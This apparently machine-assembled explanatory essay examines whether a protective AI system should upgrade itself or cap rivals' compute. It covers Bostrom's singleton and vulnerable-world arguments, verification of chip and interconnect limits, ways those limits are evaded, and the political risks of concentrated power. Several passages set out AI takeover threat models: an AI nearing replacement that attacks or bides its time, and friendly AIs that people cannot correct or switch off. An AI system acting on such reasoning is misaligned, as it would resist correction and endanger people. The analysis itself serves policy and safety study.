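The calculation needs three inputs, none of which is known even roughly: the present hazard, how much an upgrade would reduce it, and the upgrade's own risk. *Nuclear weapons*, a guide from the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, puts typical estimates of the yearly risk of some kind of nuclear war between about 0.25 and 2.5 percent. If an upgrade with a 2 percent risk halved that hazard, the reduction would offset the upgrade's risk after 16 years at the low end and in under two years at the high end. The upgrade's own risk matters just as much. Halving a yearly hazard of 0.1 percent would offset an upgrade risk of 0.2 percent after four years, but would take about 446 years to offset a risk of 20 percent.

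Testing can't easily measure such small probabilities. To be 95 percent confident that a system fails less than once in 10,000 attacks, testers would need about 30,000 realistic trials without a failure. Researchers are far from measuring reliability that precisely even for ordinary software work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that the tasks AI models completed 80 percent of the time were four to six times shorter than those they completed half the time. Its data were too limited to measure a success rate of 95 percent with any confidence.

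It is also hard to tell whether a hazard is rising or falling. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, notes that Ord has since dropped the assumption of a constant hazard, because newer analyses seemed to show that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. But a mixture of tasks can produce the same pattern. If agents start with equal numbers of hard and easy tasks, and each hour fail half of the remaining hard ones and 1 percent of the remaining easy ones, the overall failure rate falls from about 25 percent in the first hour to 4 percent in the fifth. The rate falls because most of the hard tasks have already failed, while the hazard within each task stays the same. Zhao proves that success rates for tasks of different lengths can't distinguish a falling hazard from a constant or even a rising one.

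Running each task several times shows whether the same tasks keep failing. In the data Zhao discusses, 83 percent of the sets of repeated runs had the same result every time, compared with the roughly 60 percent expected if the runs were independent. Short tests can also mislead. In four experiments on two AI models, Zhao found that asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate even on the first steps, which were identical in both versions.

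A protective system's real task can't be repeated, because each century happens only once. Fifty years without a catastrophe would be 95 percent likely if the hazard were 0.1 percent a year, and 61 percent likely if it were 1 percent. Fifty safe years would therefore be only weak evidence about which hazard people faced. Yet the difference would matter when considering an upgrade that halved the hazard but carried a one-time 2 percent risk of causing a catastrophe. The upgrade would take 40 years to offset that risk if the hazard were 0.1 percent a year, and four years if it were 1 percent.

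## How restricting rivals changes the ability required

A protective system can stay ahead by restricting its rivals as well as by upgrading itself, and an upgrade is hard to justify while nobody knows how much hazard it would remove or how much danger it would add. In the ratio contest function, a defender has to keep growing as long as its rivals do, but a finite strength is enough if it can hold every rival at or below a fixed strength.

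Suppose the cap on rivals is 1 and m, which sets how much a lead is worth, is 2:

| Defender's strength | Share of attacks stopped |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 90% |
| 10 | 99% |
| 30 | 99.9% |

Turning the formula around gives the strength D that a defender needs if an attack by a rival of strength A may succeed with a chance of at most f:

D = A × ((1 − f)/f)^(1/m)

D is finite for any f above zero and doesn't grow over time. With these values, a defender needs a strength of about 32 for a 99 percent chance of stopping ten attacks in a row, and about 316 for a thousand. The required strength depends heavily on m. Stopping 99.9 percent of attacks takes a strength of 10 if m is 3, but 999 if m is 1.

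The strength a defender needs also rises in proportion to the cap. If a hidden project reaches a strength of 10, a defender at 30 stops only 90 percent of its attacks. Ten rivals who each obey the cap but combine their strength could be just as dangerous.

### Bostrom's threshold for a power without opponents

In a chapter of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers how capable a civilization has to be if nobody opposes it. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's guide to the chapter, describes a *singleton* as an internally coordinated power with no opponents. A wise singleton is also patient and alert to existential risks. A set of abilities exceeds the *wise-singleton sustainability threshold* if a wise singleton with them could take over much of the accessible universe.

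Bostrom thinks the threshold is low and that human intelligence already exceeds it. A patient civilization without enemies can spend ten thousand years on a problem that a smarter one would solve in ten years, and it can correct any mistake that doesn't destroy it.

This doesn't show that a protective system needs little intelligence, because the definition assumes that the singleton has no opponents, and dealing with opponents is much of such a system's job. A civilization could also lose a billion people to a pandemic and still reach the stars eventually. The definition also assumes that the singleton is alert to existential risks, which may itself take a great deal of intelligence.

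The guide also quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who objects to Bostrom's broader view that much more intelligence brings much more power. Bostrom compares a superintelligence among humans to a human among mice. Davis asks whether it might be more like an elephant among mice, since elephants have large brains but don't control the world. If Davis is right, a rival who evades the cap is less dangerous, but the protector's own lead also helps less. With m at 0.5, stopping 99 percent of attacks by a rival at 1 would take a strength of about 9,800 instead of 10.

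### The case for preventive policing

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom explains why people might need to stop attacks before they begin. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed), but the urn may contain a black ball, an invention that by default destroys the civilization that makes it.

Nuclear weapons require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to produce that only nine states have them. If a battery, some glass and a piece of metal had been enough to make a bomb, governments could not have removed the ingredients from the world.

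Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction whatever the punishment. That is over 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people, and a defense that stopped 99.9 percent of them would still let eight through. He estimates that halving their number would reduce the risk by perhaps 5 or 10 percent, because the number of attackers needed to devastate civilization might be anything from one to many thousands, depending on the invention. Cutting the number of willing attackers from 8,000 to 4,000 prevents devastation only if the number needed lies between those two figures.

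Bostrom hypothesizes that, if technology keeps advancing, devastation will at some point become extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments can't reliably stop individuals, no authority can reliably settle the most dangerous conflicts between governments, and people's motives vary so widely that a few want destruction. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's people, or a drop in global output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

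To show what preventive policing might involve, Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones. AI screens the recordings and passes anything suspicious to human officers. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person a year, or less than 1 percent of the world's output. The cameras would record what people typed, so the police could rely on more observation instead of more intelligence and wouldn't need to break any codes.

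The hypothesis may be false. Bostrom considers it an open question, though he thinks nobody should be confident that it is false. According to a catalogue summary, Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance. Surveillance is not the only remedy, since a vulnerability is removed once people can afford to prevent unacceptable damage. For example, good air filters in most buildings might prevent such damage from some airborne diseases without surveillance.

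### Why good AI systems might fail to stop bad ones

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, argues that well-behaved AGIs would fail to defend people against dangerous ones in many scenarios. Attack may be easier than defense, people may not trust the good systems enough to let them act, and those systems may lack resources. Some dangers may be avoidable only by stopping anyone from building the bad system.

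Byrnes doubts that better computer security, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve these problems. That leaves three extreme measures: forcibly preventing all AGIs, relying on friendly ones that people can't correct or switch off, or building a massive defense after an AI catastrophe. He thinks all three are unlikely, partly because responsible people would hesitate to use AI aggressively and because a small mistake could be disastrous.

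A defender may not be able to use all its strength if people don't fully trust it. If they allow a defender with a strength of 30 to use only a tenth of it, the defender stops 90 percent of attacks by a rival with a strength of 1, instead of 99.9 percent. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* adds a legal reason for such limits. Unlike the attacker, a defensive AI that obeys its owners has to stay within the laws that bind them, so it might not be allowed to break into a private computer where a dangerous system is running.

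There are reasonable replies. Legislators can authorize a defensive AI to do more, much as a court can let police enter a house. Filters and software proved correct also work without permission to act against anyone. The first dangerous AI systems may also be weak. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* points out that a system about to be replaced might attack even if it would probably fail, because it would otherwise lose the chance. A failed attack could persuade people to prepare before a stronger system appeared. But people couldn't count on this warning, because a system that expected a better chance later might wait.

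### Whether an AI-enforced order could last

A cap has to hold for as long as rivals would be dangerous without it. *AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) examines whether institutions run by AI could pursue fixed goals for a very long time. Past regimes often changed because their leaders died, their subordinates rebelled or foreign enemies defeated them. AI systems don't age, and they could check one another for signs of rebellion. Finnveden et al. think such an institution could last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to create it and gave it the means to defend itself.

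The argument depends partly on digital copying. Suppose an institution stores its goals in five places, and each copy of any given part has a 1 percent chance of being corrupted between checks. If each check restores every part to the version that most copies share, an error survives only when at least three copies are corrupted between the same two checks. If failures are independent, the chance is about 1 in 100,000. The institution could also store its original AI systems and consult them when a new situation made the goals unclear.

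If the designers misunderstood their own goals, exact copying would give all five copies the same misunderstanding, and comparing them would not reveal it. An AI's goals may also be hard to separate from the rest of its thinking, as they seem to be in people, so learning about the world might change those goals. An institution could prevent this by forbidding its systems to learn, but they would then cope badly with new dangers. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman show how a cap might last once most powerful states support it, which leaves the problem of getting them to agree.

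### Inputs that others can monitor

A cap is easiest to enforce when a dangerous project needs something scarce and visible. AI chips are the best candidate, since one company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced ones, according to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Another candidate is energy. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, reports that the largest AI data centers are approaching a gigawatt, enough to power roughly a million American homes. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* lists several ways for a country to look for such sites without the other side's permission, including taking heat images, monitoring power consumption and rewarding insiders who report violations.

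Biological materials are harder to monitor because a dangerous project can be small. A machine that makes DNA can sit on a laboratory bench, and satellites can't detect its power use. Bostrom suggests having a few closely monitored companies make DNA for everyone else, rather than letting anyone buy a machine. This would make Esvelt's universal screening more realistic, but governments would still have to deal with the machines that people already own.

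*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China limit how many arithmetic operations developers can use to train a model. The coalition would also restrict dangerous research, and would verify the limits by tracking chips and checking their use.

No such agreement exists, but parts of the technology for verifying one look feasible. In 2025, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* concluded that governments could verify rules for data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. They would install special hardware in each center and build one jointly trusted center for checking sensitive records without revealing them. The paper expected verification to be much more difficult politically for mobile AI devices in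 areas such as weapons.

One method is to limit the speed of the links between chips. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly, while running a finished model requires much less exchange, so slower links could obstruct training but still permit running. If the chips must exchange 200 gigabytes after each training step, cutting the link speed from 100 gigabytes a second to 0.1 lengthens each exchange from two seconds to about 33 minutes. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes this kind of limit as promising and relatively hard to fake, despite numerous drawbacks. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* describes a minimal version that its researchers built and ran on real hardware.

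The method would fail if chips could exchange results less often during training. With one exchange every 500 steps, the 33-minute delay would average only four seconds a step. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that such advances in training would let developers combine many small data centers, so inspectors might have to monitor sites with only a few hundred chips.

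A chip's response time can also help to prove where it is. A signal in optical fiber travels about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that responds to a server within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 km away. The chip signs its response with a secret key, but anyone who extracted the key could send a false response from another device. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, covers ways to check where a chip is, who is using it and for what.

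### Hidden projects and enforcement

A limit on declared data centers doesn't cover undeclared ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests looking for them with inspections, satellite and infrared images, and records from companies that supply cooling and other equipment. A site that was underwater or otherwise well hidden, or a project spread over many small sites, would be hard to find this way.

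Several imperfect methods can together work well against a slow project. Suppose three independent methods each have a 20 percent chance per year of exposing it. A project that takes three years has an 87 percent chance of exposure, but one that takes six months has only a 28 percent chance. Anything that speeds up AI development therefore makes hidden projects harder to catch, even if the inspectors are just as skilled.

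Many chips can get past existing export controls. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia, which would be 100,000 chips at $30,000 each. Countries can also make their own. Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, runs on the company's Ascend chips, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that it has 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center. Outsiders can evidently learn a good deal about a large site without gaining any control over it.

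Governments also have to decide how much undetected cheating they would tolerate in a deal. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* compares this with the nuclear test-ban talks of 1963. The numbers each side proposed in those talks reflected political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept, rather than seismologists' findings. The treaty the two sides signed left out underground tests, the ones that needed intrusive checks.

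Once a violation is found, someone must act on it. In *AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence*, an international body could cut off the computing power it controls, while states could use shared off-switches and, in extreme cases, intervene on their own. Intervening against a small company might be simple, but attacking a nuclear-armed state's data center could start the kind of catastrophe the cap was meant to prevent. A more intelligent protective system might find violations sooner without making it safer to intervene.

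### How falling costs weaken a cap

Limiting rivals' computing power limits their abilities only as long as each ability takes the same amount of computing to achieve. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question. The cost falls about 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new, and about 4.7-fold a year two years later.

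These figures measure the cost of running a model rather than training it. They also include the effects of cheaper chips and competition between companies, neither of which would help a rival limited to a fixed number of operations. *The Price of Progress* (2025) removes those effects and finds that better algorithms account for about a threefold improvement each year.

How fast AI prices fall also depends on how they are measured. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found that prices adjusted for quality fell by about half each year over 2025 and 2026, but the price of a completed task stopped falling because newer models used more text to reason through it.

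| Measure | Yearly fall in cost | Years to become 1,000 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye, average | 13-fold | 2.7 |
| Roodman and Bye, after two years | 4.7-fold | 4.5 |
| Better algorithms alone | 3-fold | 6.3 |
| Zhu, adjusted for quality | 2.1-fold | 9.5 |
| Zhu, per completed task | None | Never |

If training became more efficient at the threefold rate, a limit equal to 100,000 of today's chips would have to fall to about 1,200 within four years to keep ability constant. At the 13-fold rate, it would have to fall that far in about 21 months. Inspectors would then have to look for ordinary-sized data centers instead of enormous ones. This may be why the proposed agreement restricts research as well as computing, although research is much harder to detect.

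If the cap on rivals weakens, the defender could soon lose the advantage shown in the first table. If a rival's strength tripled every year from 1, a defender that stayed at 30 would stop 99 percent of attacks after one year, 92 percent after two and 55 percent after three. This example is probably too pessimistic, because strength tends to rise more slowly than computing power. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests of cyberattacks, each further gain of the same size took ten times as much computing power. The defender also benefits from lower costs, and could run more copies of itself without changing its goals.

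Rivals can keep using models published before the cap took effect, because nobody can recall a model once people have copied it. In 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open models able to run on a home computer's graphics chip were a year or less behind the most advanced AI. A protective system therefore has to be strong enough to handle rivals who use these published models.

### Threats that a cap cannot remove

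Asteroids, volcanic eruptions and natural pandemics have no rival behind them, so a cap on rivals does nothing to reduce the danger from them.

New technology can be dangerous even when everyone who uses it means well. In 1954, American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo, expecting a yield of about 6 megatons. It produced about 15 because they had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium. Better reasoning might have prevented that mistake, and a civilization without rivals could still make a worse one. If people keep inventing more powerful technologies, a protective system may need more ability just to understand them. Bostrom proposes speeding up protective inventions relative to dangerous ones, which would help only when people could tell them apart in advance.

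Harm can also come from many people doing something ordinary. Bostrom imagines a worse version of global warming, in which each person gains a little from polluting and their combined pollution destroys civilization. Surveillance could show who was polluting, but governments would still have to agree on a limit.

A cap may not restrict every rival, because a powerful state might refuse to join or might already have a system above the cap. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy. According to a commenter on *Superintelligence 8*, the Soviet Union refused because it expected to be outvoted in the organization the plan would create. A state that fears permanent inferiority has a similar reason to refuse a cap that leaves one protective system far stronger than everyone else.

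### The political costs of prevention

A system able to stop every secret weapons project could also stop every secret opposition party. Bostrom acknowledges that better surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and leave people with unpopular beliefs nowhere to hide. Even honest officials would make mistakes. He expects that if a few cities were destroyed, the public might support jailing a hundred innocent people for each real plotter. With 8,000 plotters, 800,000 innocent people would be in prison.

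Governments could build a surveillance system and leave it mostly unused until a threat appeared. This might save crucial time, since Bostrom thinks the warning could be as short as hours or days, while building the system would take years. But the next government would also have the system, and it may be less scrupulous.

Concentrated power is dangerous even without cameras in every home. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes an unlikely but severe outcome in which human-level AI radically concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. A cap on rivals' AI could make this outcome more likely by reserving the most capable AI for whoever runs the protective system.

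A protective system that everyone depends on is also a single point of failure. Bostrom uses the phrase for a world government, where a harmful ideology or special interest might take power and then prevent anyone from trying an alternative. An AI system could fail in the same way if someone took control of it or if its goals were wrong from the start.

Suppose a cap on rivals reduces the yearly risk from them from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, but adds a 0.5 percent chance each year that someone captures the system or that it turns against people. The total risk falls to about 0.6 percent a year. Making the system more intelligent could then remove at most the 0.1 percentage points left from rivals, while halving the risk from the system itself would remove 0.25. If the risk from the system were above 0.9 percent a year, people would be safer without the cap.

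*AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence* proposes dividing the power to enforce a cap between states and an international body, which is meant to reduce the risk of that power falling into the wrong hands. If two independent authorities had to agree before acting, and each had a 10 percent chance of being captured, the chance that both would be captured is 1 percent. But if each also had a 10 percent chance of refusing to act in a real emergency, the chance that at least one would block a necessary response would rise to 19 percent.
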